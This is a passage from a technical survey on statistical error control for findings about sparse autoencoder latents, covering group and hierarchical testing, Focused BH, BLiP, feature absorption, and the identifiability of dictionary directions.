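All these methods count groups, so the error rate applies to concepts only if the groups match the concepts. In the CLIP group that mixes swimming pools with billiard tables, for example, the billiards latent might be the only one that predicts an outcome. Rejecting the group null would then be correct and count as a true finding, but a paper that labeled the group "water" would still report a false claim. A study could therefore have a group FDR of zero even if the label on every group were wrong.

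Ramdas and colleagues warn that inaccurate groups can also reduce power significantly, because every p-value must then meet additional misguided constraints. They allow researchers to leave latents ungrouped, which suits clustering methods that label most of a dictionary as noise. Ungrouped latents can still be findings, but they don't count towards the group FDR, so that error rate may cover only a small part of the results.

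Some latents belong to several concepts, as "tennis racket" belongs to both tennis and rackets. The multilayer knockoff filter does not allow groups at the same level to overlap, but the extended p-filter does. Under its weak rule, a latent can be a finding if at least one of its groups passes at each level, while its strong rule requires all of its groups at each level to pass. The weak rule seems better for concepts, since an outcome related to tennis need not involve other kinds of racket. But if the "tennis racket" latent is the only informative one, both group nulls are false, and a study that reports both groups has two true findings based on one latent.

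Nandi and Sarkar (2021), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Complex Multi-Way Classified Hypotheses*, also allow overlapping groups but aim to control only the overall FDR, a goal for which they consider the p-filter too conservative. They multiply each p-value by a weight based on the share of true nulls in its groups, then apply Benjamini-Hochberg. Their method suits a researcher who wants as many individual latents as possible. It doesn't control the share of false concepts, and it could widen the gap between the two counts by adding more fragments of concepts already on the list.

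### Large groups

Larger groups are more likely to contain an informative latent by chance. If 1% of latents are related to the outcome, a random group of ten has about a 10% chance of containing at least one of them, and a random group of 200 has about an 87% chance. With enough text, most random groups of 200 would be significant and nearly all of those findings would be true, even though the groups have no meaning. Levinson's control with random groups would reveal this problem.

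Large groups also turn up in carefully designed studies. Guo, Renaux and colleagues applied their test to 46 growth traits in yeast and 4,410 genetic markers, starting with all the markers and moving to smaller groups. They found significant groups for every trait, but some had more than 1,000 members. A group that large narrows the signal only to more than a fifth of the markers.

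## Testing from coarse groups down to single latents

Knowing that some latent in a group of 1,000 is informative is rarely enough, but the data may not support a claim about anything smaller. Hierarchical testing avoids fixing one group size in advance. It starts with the largest group in a tree of nested groups and moves to smaller ones for as long as the evidence allows.

Meinshausen (2008), in *Hierarchical testing of variable importance*, proposed the standard procedure. The researcher first builds a tree without looking at the outcome. The root is the set of all p latents, every group divides into smaller groups that don't overlap, and the smallest groups are single latents. For genetic variants, Renaux, Buzdugan and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical inference for genome-wide association studies*, build the tree either from squared correlations or from blocks of neighbouring positions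 on the genome. Testing follows three rules:

1. Test the group null of the root at level α.
2. Test a smaller group only if the group that contains it was significant.
3. Call a group significant if its p-value is at most α × (size of the group) / p.

The findings are the smallest significant groups, meaning those with no significant group inside them.

This keeps the FWER over the whole tree at or below α, however many groups it has. The outermost true-null groups are those that don't lie inside a larger group whose null is also true. They can't overlap, so their sizes add up to at most p and their thresholds to at most α. A false finding anywhere in the tree requires first falsely rejecting one of these groups, which happens with probability at most α.

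### A tree of eight latents

Suppose a tree divides eight latents into halves, pairs and single latents, and α is 0.05. Latents 1 and 2 are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, like the pair described earlier that is highly significant together but not separately. Latents 5 and 6 each have a modest signal, and the other four have none. Apart from the near-duplicates, no two latents are correlated. Each test asks whether a group adds information given the latents outside it:

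| Group | Threshold | p-value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.05 | below 10⁻²⁰ | yes |
| 1 to 4 | 0.025 | below 10⁻²⁰ | yes |
| 5 to 8 | 0.025 | 0.001 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | 0.0125 | below 10⁻²⁰ | yes |
| 3 and 4 | 0.0125 | 0.47 | no |
| 5 and 6 | 0.0125 | 0.0002 | yes |
| 7 and 8 | 0.0125 | 0.65 | no |
| 1 | 0.00625 | 0.16 | no |
| 2 | 0.00625 | 0.90 | no |
| 5 | 0.00625 | 0.001 | yes |
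| 6 | 0.00625 | 0.01 | no |

The two findings are the pair of near-duplicates and latent 5. A Bonferroni correction over the eight single latents would also use a threshold of 0.00625, but only latent 5 would pass it. Testing down the tree adds the pair without making the tests of single latents stricter. Renaux and colleagues describe the same behaviour in genetics, where the method reports small groups of variants if the signal is strong relative to the correlations and large groups if it is weak.

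However, the tree has to group the near-duplicates together. If they were in different halves and carried the only signal, each half would look redundant given the other. Testing would then stop at the root, and we could conclude only that at least one of the eight latents matters. BLiP, covered in the next section, can choose among groups that don't form a tree.

### Using the level that failed tests leave over

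Latent 6 has a real signal but narrowly misses its threshold. Mandozzi and Bühlmann (2016), in *Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting With Correlated Variables*, use a refinement that would find it by testing latents 5 and 6 individually at their pair's threshold of 0.0125. This works because if the pair is truly informative, at least one of the two latents is, so at most one of their individual nulls can be true. If the pair was a false finding, the error has already been counted. The argument fails for exact copies, so a researcher should remove them first.

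Renaux and Bühlmann (2021), in *Efficient Multiple Testing Adjustment for Hierarchical Inference*, reach the same threshold in this example by a different route. In the original procedure, the level assigned to latents 3, 4, 7 and 8 goes to waste once their pairs fail. Their rule passes it on to the groups that are still waiting:

threshold = (α − level used by final findings) × (size of the group) / (total size of all waiting groups)

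After the pairs are tested, four single latents are left to test, and no finding is final yet. Each latent gets a significance level of 0.05 × 1/4 = 0.0125, so latent 6 passes.

The gain is largest when the signal follows a single branch. If only one group is significant at each level of an evenly divided tree, every test below the root uses a threshold of 0.025, even for single latents. There is no gain if every group above the single latents is significant, because no significance level is left over. Renaux and Bühlmann proved that for every finding of the original procedure, their rule makes at least one that is the same or lies inside it.

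### Getting through the top of the tree

The descent can also end too early. Suppose 512 uncorrelated latents include one informative latent with a z-statistic of 4. Its p-value is 0.00006, which passes a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0001. But a chi-squared test of the root sums the squared z-statistics of all 512 latents. The informative latent adds only about 16 to that sum, while the noise from the other 511 has a standard deviation of about 32. The root would be significant in about one study in eight, and in the others the researcher would stop at the root without testing the informative latent.

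A Simes p-value avoids this loss. For a single strong latent, it equals the latent's p-value multiplied by the size of the group. The threshold is also proportional to the size of the group, so if a latent passes the Bonferroni threshold, every group containing it passes too. But a Simes test built from conditional p-values can't detect a signal shared by near-duplicates. Latents 1 and 2, for example, would have a Simes p-value of 0.32. Which test is better depends on whether the signal is in one latent or shared among several that overlap.

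Joint tests are also harder to calculate when a dictionary has more latents than texts. Mandozzi and Bühlmann solve this by splitting the texts in half. A lasso selects latents on one half, and an F-test on the other half tests each group using only its selected members. A group with no selected members gets a p-value of 1. They repeat this over many random splits and combine the p-values.

Their guarantee requires the lasso to keep every informative latent. If it fails with probability δ in each of B splits, the bound on the FWER rises from α to at most α + Bδ. Near-duplicates make such failures likely. If the lasso drops latent 1 and keeps its near-duplicate, latent 2, then latent 2 will appear informative because latent 1 is no longer in the model. Mandozzi and Bühlmann acknowledge that any selection method is unlikely to meet this requirement when correlations are high, though their procedure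 still worked well in their experiments.

### False discovery rates on a tree

With thousands of latents, researchers may prefer to control the false discovery rate (FDR). *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate–Controlling Methodology* (Yekutieli, 2008) treats all groups with the same parent as a family. It applies Benjamini-Hochberg at level q to the top family, then to the children of each significant group, and so on down the tree. The FDR over all findings is at most 2 × 1.44 × q, so a target of 0.05 requires q ≈ 0.0174.

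This bound assumes independent tests, which nested groups of latents can't provide because a parent's test uses the same latents as its children's tests. Lynch and Guo (2016), in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses*, proved FDR control under positive dependence with thresholds that rise as findings accumulate. For group i, the threshold is

α × (ℓᵢ / ℓ) × (mᵢ + r − 1) / mᵢ

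where ℓᵢ/ℓ is the share of all single latents that are in the group, mᵢ is the number of tests in the group's part of the tree, including its own, and r is the number of findings down to the current level.

They illustrate it with seven tests, which can be read as four latents, a to d, in two pairs. The table compares three sets of thresholds for a target of 0.05. The first holds the FWER, as Meinshausen does, the second applies Benjamini-Hochberg by family, and the third uses the rising thresholds:

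| Group | p-value | FWER | By family | Rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0174 | 0.05 |
| a, b | 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.0174 | 0.033 |
| c, d | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.0087 | 0.033 |
| c | 0.03 | 0.0125 | 0.0087 | 0.05 |
| d | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0174 | 0.05 |

All three methods find the root and the pair of c and d, and none tests a or b. Only the method with rising thresholds also finds c and d as single latents.

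Absorption can violate positive dependence, but Lynch and Guo also give a stricter version of their procedure that allows arbitrary dependence. In this tree, it divides the thresholds by at most 1.76, while the usual correction for a flat list of seven tests divides them by 2.59.

A latent such as "tennis racket" may belong under two parents, which a tree doesn't allow. *DAGGER* (Ramdas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to directed acyclic graphs, in which a node can have several parents but no path leads back to its start. It tests a node only after all its parents are significant, and it divides the node's weight in the thresholds equally among them. It never uses a child's p-value to test the parent, so a researcher can skip the tests below a parent that isn't significant.

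### Counting only the finest findings

In the example with latents a to d, c passed at 0.03 partly because the root and the pair had already counted as findings. If all seven tests were significant, the threshold for a single latent would be 0.0875, which is more lenient than the 0.05 for a test on its own. The rule controls the FDR, but over a list that counts the root, the pair and the latent as three findings.

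A reader would probably count the findings for c, the pair containing it and the root as one, because a claim about c already implies that the pair and the root contain an informative latent. The larger groups are also more likely to be true findings, so counting them separately tends to lower the share of findings that are false without adding much information. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, give an example with six findings, one of them false. Keeping only the finest finding on each branch leaves three, including the false one, so the false share doubles from 1/6 to 1/3.

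This problem doesn't affect the FWER. If the full list probably contains no false findings, neither does any part of it. For the FDR, Katsevich and colleagues propose Focused BH, in which the researcher chooses a filter before testing, such as "keep only the finest findings". For each possible p-value threshold t, the method estimates the false share as

(number of tests × t) / (number of findings left after filtering)

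and uses the largest t for which this is at most the target. Applying it to the seven p-values above, including those of a (0.6) and b (0.85), gives these estimates:

| t | Findings before filtering | Finest findings | Estimate, all findings | Estimate, finest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | the pair c, d | the pair c, d | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | the root and the pair | the pair c, d | 0.035 | 0.07 |
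| 0.03 | the root, the pair and c | c | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | the root, the pair, c and d | c and d | 0.0875 | 0.175 |

With a target of 0.1, ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg accepts the last row, and filtering then leaves c and d as separate findings. Focused BH stops at t = 0.01 and reports only the pair.

Katsevich and colleagues proved that Focused BH controls the FDR of the finest findings on a tree if the p-values are positively dependent. They used it to test a genetic variant for associations with 3,265 disease codes in the UK Biobank, a large health database, with a target of 0.05. Focused BH found 24 associations. Benjamini-Hochberg followed by filtering found 28, but it doesn't guarantee FDR control after filtering. Testing only the most specific codes found 20, and a method that controls the FWER found 13. Yekutieli's method, adjusted to control errors among the finest findings, found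 one. It does best when signals are concentrated in one part of the tree, and here they were spread over at least ten classes of disease.

### Averaging errors by family

In *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (2017), Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues list three ways to count findings on a tree: all of them, only those at a chosen level, or only the finest. They also define an error rate in which a family's weight does not depend on how many findings it contains. For a tree with groups and single latents, this error rate is the expected value of an average over the significant groups, where each group contributes the proportion of its findings that are false.

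Suppose one group has 40 correct latents, all fragments of the same concept, and another has one correct latent and one false one. Across both groups, 1 in 42 findings is false, or about 2%. The false shares within the groups are 0% and 50%, which average to 25%. This average weights the two groups equally, so the 40 fragments don't dilute the error in the other group.

TreeBH applies Benjamini-Hochberg to each family with a target that depends on how many groups passed at the level above. If 10 of 100 groups are significant and the overall target is 0.05, it tests the latents within each significant group with a target of 0.05 × 10/100 = 0.005. For the same number of significant groups, searching more groups therefore makes the target within each one stricter, an adjustment that ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg within each group would not make.

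Bogomolov and colleagues mainly use Simes p-values for the groups. With the same target at every level, each significant group contains at least one significant latent. This makes the results easy to read, but this version can never report a pair of near-duplicates as a group without also reporting at least one of them individually. In the tree of eight, it would miss latents 1 and 2 with conditional p-values and would probably report both with marginal p-values.

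### A parent latent is not a set

In the trees so far, a parent is a set and its children are parts of it. Any informative latent in a child is also in the parent, so if the parent's null is true, the nulls of all its children are true too. Ramdas, Chen and colleagues distinguish this kind of graph from one where a node has "a separate, possibly unrelated hypothesis".

SAE hierarchies are usually of this second kind. A "dog" latent doesn't contain a "corgi" latent. They are separate dictionary entries, so whether one predicts an outcome doesn't logically settle whether the other does. *Tree SAE* (2026) explains that earlier work links a parent to a child by activation coverage, which means roughly that the parent fires when the child does. This rule tends to make latents that fire very often the parents of many others. If one of these parents is uninformative, it could stop a top-down test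 from reaching any of the latents below it.

Absorption causes the same problem even when the hierarchy is correct. In the toy model, the parent feature is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. Suppose the outcome depends only on the child feature, and the child latent has a marginal z of 10. Without absorption, the parent latent has a z of 4.0, so testing continues to the child latent. With full absorption, the parent latent's z is about −1.1, so testing stops there and the researcher misses the child latent.

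The parent latent can miss an effect even when the outcome depends only on the parent feature. Suppose four children each absorb cases that make up 6% of inputs, which leaves the parent latent firing on 1%. If a perfect parent latent would have a z of 10, the actual one has a z of 1.7, while each child has a z of 4.4. A top-down test that starts with the parent latent will therefore usually miss the strong relationship between the parent feature and the outcome.

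A conditional test usually stops at the parent latent too if the outcome depends only on the child feature, because the parent's conditional null is then true even without absorption.

These failures reduce power but don't make the findings invalid. The argument for FWER control requires only valid p-values, thresholds that add up correctly and a tree fixed in advance, so it works for parent latents as well as for sets. A study could therefore control its error rate and still miss most of what the dictionary contains. But some refinements become invalid. Mandozzi and Bühlmann's more lenient threshold for the last two latents relies on at least one of them being informative if their parent is, and a significant "dog" latent doesn't guarantee that any breed latent is informative.

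### Putting the parent in a group with its descendants

The solution is to define each node as the parent latent together with all its descendants. The "dog" node contains the "dog" latent, the "corgi" latent and the latents for other breeds. The "dog" latent alone is one of the smaller groups below that node, alongside its former children. Each node is again a set that contains the nodes below it, so the group null applies.

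For the parent latent with four absorbing children, a joint test of all five latents has a chi-squared statistic of about 100 with five degrees of freedom, and a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸. In a dictionary of 512 latents, the threshold for this group is 0.05 × 5/512, or about 0.0005, so the group passes as long as the groups above it do. The threshold for single latents is about 0.0001. Each child has a p-value of about 0.00001 when tested alone, so it also passes, but the parent doesn't.

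The procedure now finds the signal, but it reports four specific latents for an outcome that depends only on the general feature. All four findings are true, because each child latent covers cases on which no other latent fires. Each covers only part of one concept, however, and a rule that keeps only the finest findings keeps these four and drops the group. A researcher who wants to make a claim about the whole concept should therefore report the family and use an error rate calculated over families.

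Bogomolov and Nandi (2025), in *Leveraging the group structure of hypotheses for more powerful multiple testing*, describe a similar technique called smoothing, which combines each node's p-value with those of all its descendants. In their simulations with the strongest signals at the bottom of the tree, top-down methods did much worse than a weighted form of Focused BH, but smoothing removed most of the difference.

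Smoothing is valid only if a null parent implies null descendants. If a researcher applies it to separate latents, a small combined p-value may come entirely from the "corgi" latent and provide no evidence about the "dog" latent. The same p-value can support the claim that at least one latent in the family is informative, provided the combination method is valid for the dependence among the latents.

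Focused BH can also work with the original SAE hierarchy, since it uses all the p-values at once and can reject a child's null without first rejecting its parent's. The UK Biobank analysis was similar, because the null for a general disease code didn't imply the nulls for the specific codes below it. Bogomolov and Nandi's weighted version also estimates the share of true nulls in each family and favours families that seem to contain many signals. The proof that it controls the FDR assumes independent p-values, but it also did so in their simulations with positive dependence.

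But keeping only the finest findings doesn't suit every hierarchy. If "dog" and "corgi" are both significant, this filter drops "dog". That makes sense if "dog" is a group containing the "corgi" latent, but if "dog" is a separate latent, the filter discards a result that "corgi" doesn't imply.

### Applications to neural networks

No published study appears to have applied these tree procedures to SAE latents. Enkhbayar's suggestions for future work include selecting groups first and then refining the selection within them, mainly to avoid discarding rare latents before the test.

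In the closest application, *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses Meinshausen's procedure on the units of a neural network, one layer at a time. The root of the tree is the whole layer, and the smallest groups are single units. The study tests both the units' activations and scores for their relevance to the network's classes. It builds the tree from a separate sample and first removes units whose scores never vary, since they can't be clustered. An SAE study would likewise have to remove latents that never fire.

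The FWER in that study applies to each layer's tree separately. A researcher who searches twelve layers and wants an overall FWER of 0.05 could test each tree at 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Copies of a latent at successive layers would still count as separate findings because they are in different trees.

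## Letting the data set the resolution

A researcher using a testing tree can't report two near-duplicates as a pair if the tree puts them in different halves. The researcher could instead list many possible groups, let them overlap, and report the smallest ones that the data support. Spector and Janson (2022) propose a method for this, BLiP, in *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming*.

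They use two variables with a correlation of 0.99 to show why nobody can fix the right group size in advance. Only one of the two affects the outcome. If its marginal z-statistic is typically about 5, a joint test of the pair almost always succeeds, while a test of the single variable succeeds less than 5% of the time. The single test becomes reliable only once the marginal z reaches about 35, by the formula for near-duplicates given earlier. The right unit is therefore the pair if the effect is modest and the single variable if it is very strong, but the researcher doesn't know the strength beforehand.

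### From posterior probabilities to findings

BLiP starts from a posterior distribution, which combines the researcher's prior assumptions with the data. A common model is a regression of the outcome on all the latents, with a prior under which most coefficients are exactly zero. A latent carries signal if its coefficient isn't zero, so with this model BLiP addresses the conditional null. A sampling algorithm draws thousands of possible sets of signal-carrying latents, each in proportion to its posterior probability. For any group G, the share of these sets that include at least one member of G estimates p(G), the probability that G contains a signal.

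Geneticists already work with such probabilities. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025) describes their "credible sets", groups of variants with a high probability, such as 0.95, of containing at least one causal variant. Choosing a good list of groups is difficult because the number of possible groups is enormous.

A single latent is a more informative finding than a group of ten, so BLiP gives each group a weight w(G). By default, this is 1 divided by the number of members. The resolution-weighted power of a list is the total weight of its true findings. Let x(G) be 1 if the list includes group G and 0 if it doesn't. BLiP then chooses the list that maximises the expected power,

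Σ p(G) × w(G) × x(G)

while meeting two constraints:

Σ (1 − p(G) − q) × x(G) ≤ 0

Σ x(G) ≤ 1 for every latent, adding up only the groups that contain it

The constraint with q controls the FDR by keeping the expected number of false findings, which is the sum of 1 − p(G) over the list, at or below q times the length of the list. The other constraint prevents overlap, so a latent and a pair that contains it can't both count as findings.

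Suppose latents 1 and 2 are near-duplicates. Each has a probability of 0.5 on its own, but the probability that at least one carries signal is 0.99. Latent 3 is unrelated to them and has a probability of 0.97. With q = 0.05, these are some of the possible lists:

| List | Expected power | Expected false share |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 3 | 0.97 | 3% |
| The pair 1 and 2, and latent 3 | 1.465 | 2% |
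| Latent 1 and latent 3 | 1.47 | 26.5% |
| Latents 1, 2 and 3 separately | 1.97 | 34% |
| One group of all three | 0.33 | below 1% |

BLiP reports the pair and latent 3, because the two lists with more power break the FDR limit.

That result could change if the study had other strong findings, because the limit applies to the average over the list. With 18 more findings that are practically certain, listing latents 1, 2 and 3 separately would give an expected false share of 1.03/21, or 4.9%. BLiP would then split the pair, although one of the two latents is almost certainly a false finding. Spector and Janson call this free-riding. A stricter version of BLiP prevents it by requiring every group on the list to have a probability of at least 1 − q. Readers tend to consider findings about latents one at a time, so the stricter version seems better for SAEs.

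Finding the best list exactly can take too long when there are millions of candidates, so BLiP first lets x(G) take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program that standard software solves quickly. In a test with more than 50,000 candidate groups, typically fewer than ten values came out as fractions, and BLiP resolved those in a small second step. The fractional solution also gives an upper limit on the expected power of any valid list drawn from the same candidates, and BLiP's power in that test was indistinguishable from this limit.

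### Many candidate groups without a correction

Benjamini-Hochberg limits the share of discoveries that are false, averaged over repetitions of a study, while BLiP limits that share averaged over what the posterior leaves uncertain given the observed data. If the posterior is correct, BLiP's limit holds however many groups the researcher considers. Spector and Janson (2024) suggest that a researcher could pool the clusters from a thousand clustering algorithms.

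For an SAE, the candidates could include clusters of decoder directions, groups of latents that fire together, and every parent latent with its descendants. The researcher could include each kind at several settings, so they wouldn't have to choose between, say, 512 and 768 clusters beforehand. A tree-based method would need a single hierarchy, or a separate correction for each hierarchy if there were several.

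### Gains in genetics and astronomy

Spector and Janson applied BLiP to UK Biobank data on about 337,000 people and 19 million genetic variants. More than 40% of the variants had a correlation of at least 0.99 with a nearby variant. An earlier team had analysed the data with SuSiE, a method that approximates the posterior and builds credible sets one signal at a time. Running BLiP on the same posterior raised resolution-weighted power by 30–50% for the four traits, which included height and cardiovascular disease. The number of findings rose by only 15–20%, so part of the gain came from narrowing groups that SuSiE had already found. A catalogue of other genetic studies supported 45–65% of the new findings, similar to the share for the original findings.

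The astronomical test used an image of a crowded star cluster, where blur makes neighbouring stars hard to separate. The candidates were about 280 million overlapping circles of various sizes. With a target FDR of 0.05, BLiP had more than twice the power of a method that reported every star within a region of one fixed size. Sharper images from the Hubble Space Telescope showed which findings were true, and the proportion of false findings was close to the target. This is stronger evidence than the genetic result, since nobody has a complete list of causal variants to check against. Across the two applications, Spector and Janson report power gains of 30–120%.

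In simulations with highly correlated variables, BLiP often had at least double the power of Focused BH, which controls the FDR of the finest findings on a tree. However, Spector and Janson generated those data from a sparse linear model, the same kind they used to calculate the posterior. An SAE's latents and an outcome may not be related in that way.

### When the posterior is wrong

BLiP's guarantee holds only if the posterior probabilities are accurate, and near-duplicates make them hard to calculate. A sampler may start with latent 1 in its set of informative latents and never replace it with latent 2. It would then give latent 1 a probability of 1 and latent 2 a probability of 0, and BLiP would report latent 1 alone. In simulations with a single short run of the sampler, the FDR was up to three times its target. Combining ten short runs with random starting points restored control of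 the FDR, because different runs got stuck on different variables.

A poor guess at the number of signals did less harm. BLiP still controlled the FDR in simulations where the expected number of signals under the prior was nine times the true number.

SAEs could also violate the prior because splitting produces clusters of signals. Spector and Janson (2024) designed BLiP for problems in which the signals are sparse and don't necessarily occur in clusters. If an outcome depends on the time of year, for example, all twelve month latents may be informative. Under a prior that treats latents as independent, evidence that the January latent is informative doesn't raise the probability that the February latent is too. A researcher could write a prior that links the latents in a family, but would have to choose the families first.

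Gablenz and Sabatti (2024), in *Catch me if you can*, also look for the most precise findings among overlapping individual and group hypotheses. They use e-values, an alternative to p-values, calculated from knockoffs. Their method doesn't need a posterior, but the knockoffs must match the distribution of the latents, which is difficult with sparse activations.

### Whether one latent is the true one

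In genetics, there is a fact about which of two highly correlated variants is responsible for a disease. Changing the causal variant might help to cure the disease, while changing the other might do nothing. Assigning each variant a probability of 0.5 expresses a researcher's uncertainty about that fact, which more data can reduce.

When two SAE latents are highly correlated, there may be no fact about which one is the true predictor. Suppose a feature F of the model affects the outcome. Two latents, trained with different seeds, each measure F with a small independent error, and their correlation is 0.99. The best prediction of F uses both latents equally, because averaging them cancels some of the error. Both therefore have nonzero coefficients in the full regression, and neither is the true predictor.

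If each latent has a marginal z of 10, its conditional z is only about 0.7. A sparse prior would then give each a probability of about 0.5, and BLiP would report the pair, as it would for two genetic variants it couldn't tell apart. With 50 times as much data, each conditional z would be about 5, and BLiP would probably report the two latents separately, even though there is still only one feature. In genetics, more data would instead narrow the finding to the causal variant.

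If two latents are exact copies, the predictions are the same whether the whole effect is given to one, given to the other, or divided between them. The data can't favour any of these options, so the probability of 0.5 for each copy comes from the prior alone. Absorption also leaves no single true latent, because it makes both parent and child informative. With enough data, BLiP would report both.

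It is still meaningful to claim that at least one latent in the group adds information about the outcome, given the latents outside the group. This can be true whether one member carries the feature, all of them do, or each covers different cases. A geneticist treats a group as a shortlist to narrow down in later work, but for an SAE researcher the group may be the complete answer. In that case, it would be misleading to say that one of the latents tracks the feature but we don't know which.

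Some groups of latents do resemble a geneticist's shortlist. The members of the CLIP "pool" group, for example, stand for different concepts, so it makes sense to ask which of them predicts the outcome. The researcher has to judge whether a group's members stand for different concepts by looking at what each one responds to.

### Weights that reward fragments

The default weights suit a shortlist of separate candidates. Spector and Janson (2024) defend counting a pair of perfectly correlated variables as half a finding, but only if the two represent distinct scientific hypotheses, and fragments of one concept don't.

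Suppose an outcome depends on a concept that an SAE has split into 40 latents, and the data are strong enough to give each latent a probability of almost 1. Reporting the latents separately has a total weight of about 40, while reporting them as one group has a weight of about 1/40, so BLiP reports 40 findings. These findings also allow more unrelated false findings at the same false discovery rate, as they do under Benjamini-Hochberg.

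BLiP accepts other weights, so a researcher could give each of the 40 fragments a weight of 1/40 and the whole family a weight of 1. Reporting all 40 fragments would then be worth the same as reporting the family if every fragment is certain. If the fragments are uncertain but the family isn't, reporting the family is worth more. Spector and Janson note that BLiP can also control a weighted FDR. With these weights, 40 true fragments and one unrelated false latent of weight 1 would have a false share of 50%, instead of 2% with equal weights.

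To set such weights, however, the researcher must already know which latents belong to the same concept. The outcome data can show how precisely a signal can be located among the latents, but not whether several latents are parts of the same concept.

### The dictionary is also an estimate

BLiP treats the dictionary as fixed. A probability of 0.97 for latent 3 refers to an entry in one trained SAE, and an SAE trained with another seed may have no such entry. Guan-Ju Peng (2026), in *Honest Physical-Support Inference after Latent Dictionary Learning*, examines what researchers can claim about the true directions when they have only an estimate of the dictionary. (This is not the Peng who worked on the recovery principle.)

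In Guan-Ju Peng's model, the training data are N vectors, each a sparse weighted sum of unknown directions plus noise. Several of these directions form a block of "children" that lie close to a common parent direction. Another lies well away from the block. After training, the researcher measures a new signal T times to find out which directions it contains.

Let s be the separation within the block, meaning roughly the distance between two child directions of length 1. Their cosine similarity is 1 − s²/2, so a separation of 0.2 corresponds to a similarity of 0.98. Let r be the number of children in the new signal, β the smallest strength that a child can have in it, and σ the noise in each measurement. Each of these claims requires a different quantity to be large:

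| Claim | Quantity that must be large |
|---|---|
| The signal comes from the block | T × r²β²/σ² |
| It contains these particular children | T × β²s²/σ² |
| Those children point in these directions | N × s⁶ |

The block is easiest to name because, as a whole, it is far from the separate direction. Naming a child is harder because it requires distinguishing signals whose difference is only on the order of s.

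The claim about directions depends on the training data. Measurements of the new signal may clearly show that entries 1 and 2 of the trained dictionary are active. But a second dictionary, with the block rotated, may fit the training data about equally well, and its entries 1 and 2 have different directions. The researcher then knows which entries are active but not which directions they represent. Guan-Ju Peng argues that only the block is a justified finding in this case.

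The proposed method therefore keeps every dictionary compatible with the training data instead of picking one. For each dictionary, it finds the combinations of children that fit the new signal, then reports all the sets of directions that remain possible. If these sets differ only within the block, the researcher can identify the block but not the children.

In an SAE study, the unlabelled training tokens correspond to N, and the labelled texts correspond roughly to the T measurements. Labelling more texts helps BLiP separate two latents, but it doesn't improve the dictionary that defines them.

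### Why the separation counts to the sixth power

A block of three children shows where the power of six comes from, although the model itself has at least four. Seen along the parent direction, the tips of the three children form an equilateral triangle around the centre. Each tip is at a distance s from the centre, and φ is the angle by which the triangle has rotated. The horizontal coordinates of the tips have these sums:

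- The coordinates add up to 0.
- Their squares add up to 3s²/2.
- Their cubes add up to (3s³/4) × cos 3φ.

The first two sums are the same for every φ, so statistics that depend only on the centre and spread of the block can't be used to detect its rotation. The sum of cubes is the lowest-power sum that changes with φ, and it is proportional to s³. Guan-Ju Peng proved that a small rotation likewise changes the distribution of the training data by an amount proportional to s³. Statistical information grows with the square of this change, so each training vector contributes information proportional to s⁶, and N vectors contribute information proportional to N × s⁶.

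The typical error in the angle is therefore about 1/(√N × s³). Rotating the block by a small angle moves each child by about s times that angle, so the error in a child's direction is about

1/(√N × s²)

This error can't exceed roughly s, because the researcher already knows where the block is. For the error to be small compared with s, N × s⁶ must be large. If the separation is halved, the researcher therefore needs 2⁶ = 64 times as much training data to keep the error in the directions at the same fraction of s, and 16 times as much to keep the same absolute error.

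| Separation s | Cosine similarity | Measurements needed to name a child | Training data needed to find its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 4 times as many | 64 times as much |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 16 times as many | 4,096 times as much |

More measurements of the new signal can't always make up for too little training data. Suppose the signal contains two children in equal strength. Its value then depends only on their sum. A rotation can move both children without changing that sum, and no number of measurements would detect it. If the strengths differ, the rotation changes the signal, so more measurements help.

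Guan-Ju Peng proved that, once the block and its active children are clear, no method with the same guarantee of including the truth can improve on this method's worst-case resolution by more than a constant factor.

A follow-up by Guan-Ju Peng (2026), *Physical-Support Confidence Sets for Highly Coherent Dictionaries*, tests the theory on artificial data. One experiment measured how the difference between two orientations of a block shrinks with s and found an exponent of 5.94, close to the predicted 6. Another compared 216 possible explanations of simulated signals, each with its own dictionary. In all five datasets that qualified for the comparison, choosing a single explanation gave a precise location within a block of similar directions, but the full set of explanations that fitted the data supported only the block.

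### How far this is from SAEs in use

The theory assumes that the researcher knows which directions form the block, how the hierarchy is arranged and how large s is, but a researcher using an SAE has to estimate all of this. The model has one block, one separate direction and a small fixed number of dimensions, while SAEs have tens of thousands of latents or more. There is no efficient algorithm for problems of that size. The main version of the model also assumes that directions are active independently and that their strengths can be positive or negative, but features in language models often occur together, and most SAEs allow only positive activations.

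Guan-Ju Peng shows that the same limit applies to any larger dictionary model that contains such a block. Sparsity matters in this theory because, if the children in a symmetrical block were always active together, no amount of training data would reveal their separate directions. Block-sparse featurizers avoid this problem by treating the whole block as the unit.

Whether the amount of training data limits real SAEs is less clear. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens. With that N and the unknown constants set to 1, N × s⁶ reaches 1 when s is about 0.02, a cosine similarity above 0.9997. If the block is active on only 10 tokens in a million, only 80,000 tokens are informative, and the similarity is about 0.99. On this rough calculation, a shortage of data would matter mainly for rare features with very similar directions.

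Training causes other errors that the theory leaves out. SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn some different features, and longer training doesn't fully fix this. The training objective also favours absorption, even with more data.

A practical substitute for Guan-Ju Peng's method is to train several SAEs with different seeds, repeat the analysis in each, and report the most specific claim that holds in all of them. For example, if a family of compass latents predicts the outcome under every seed, but the informative "north" latent appears under only some seeds, the researcher should report the family. This procedure has no formal guarantee, because a few trained SAEs don't cover all the dictionaries consistent with the data, and a bias in the training objective would affect them all.

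## Units for claims about cause

The tests so far measure whether latents predict an outcome. A different unit can be best for claims about the effects of ablating or steering them.

### What observed activations leave open

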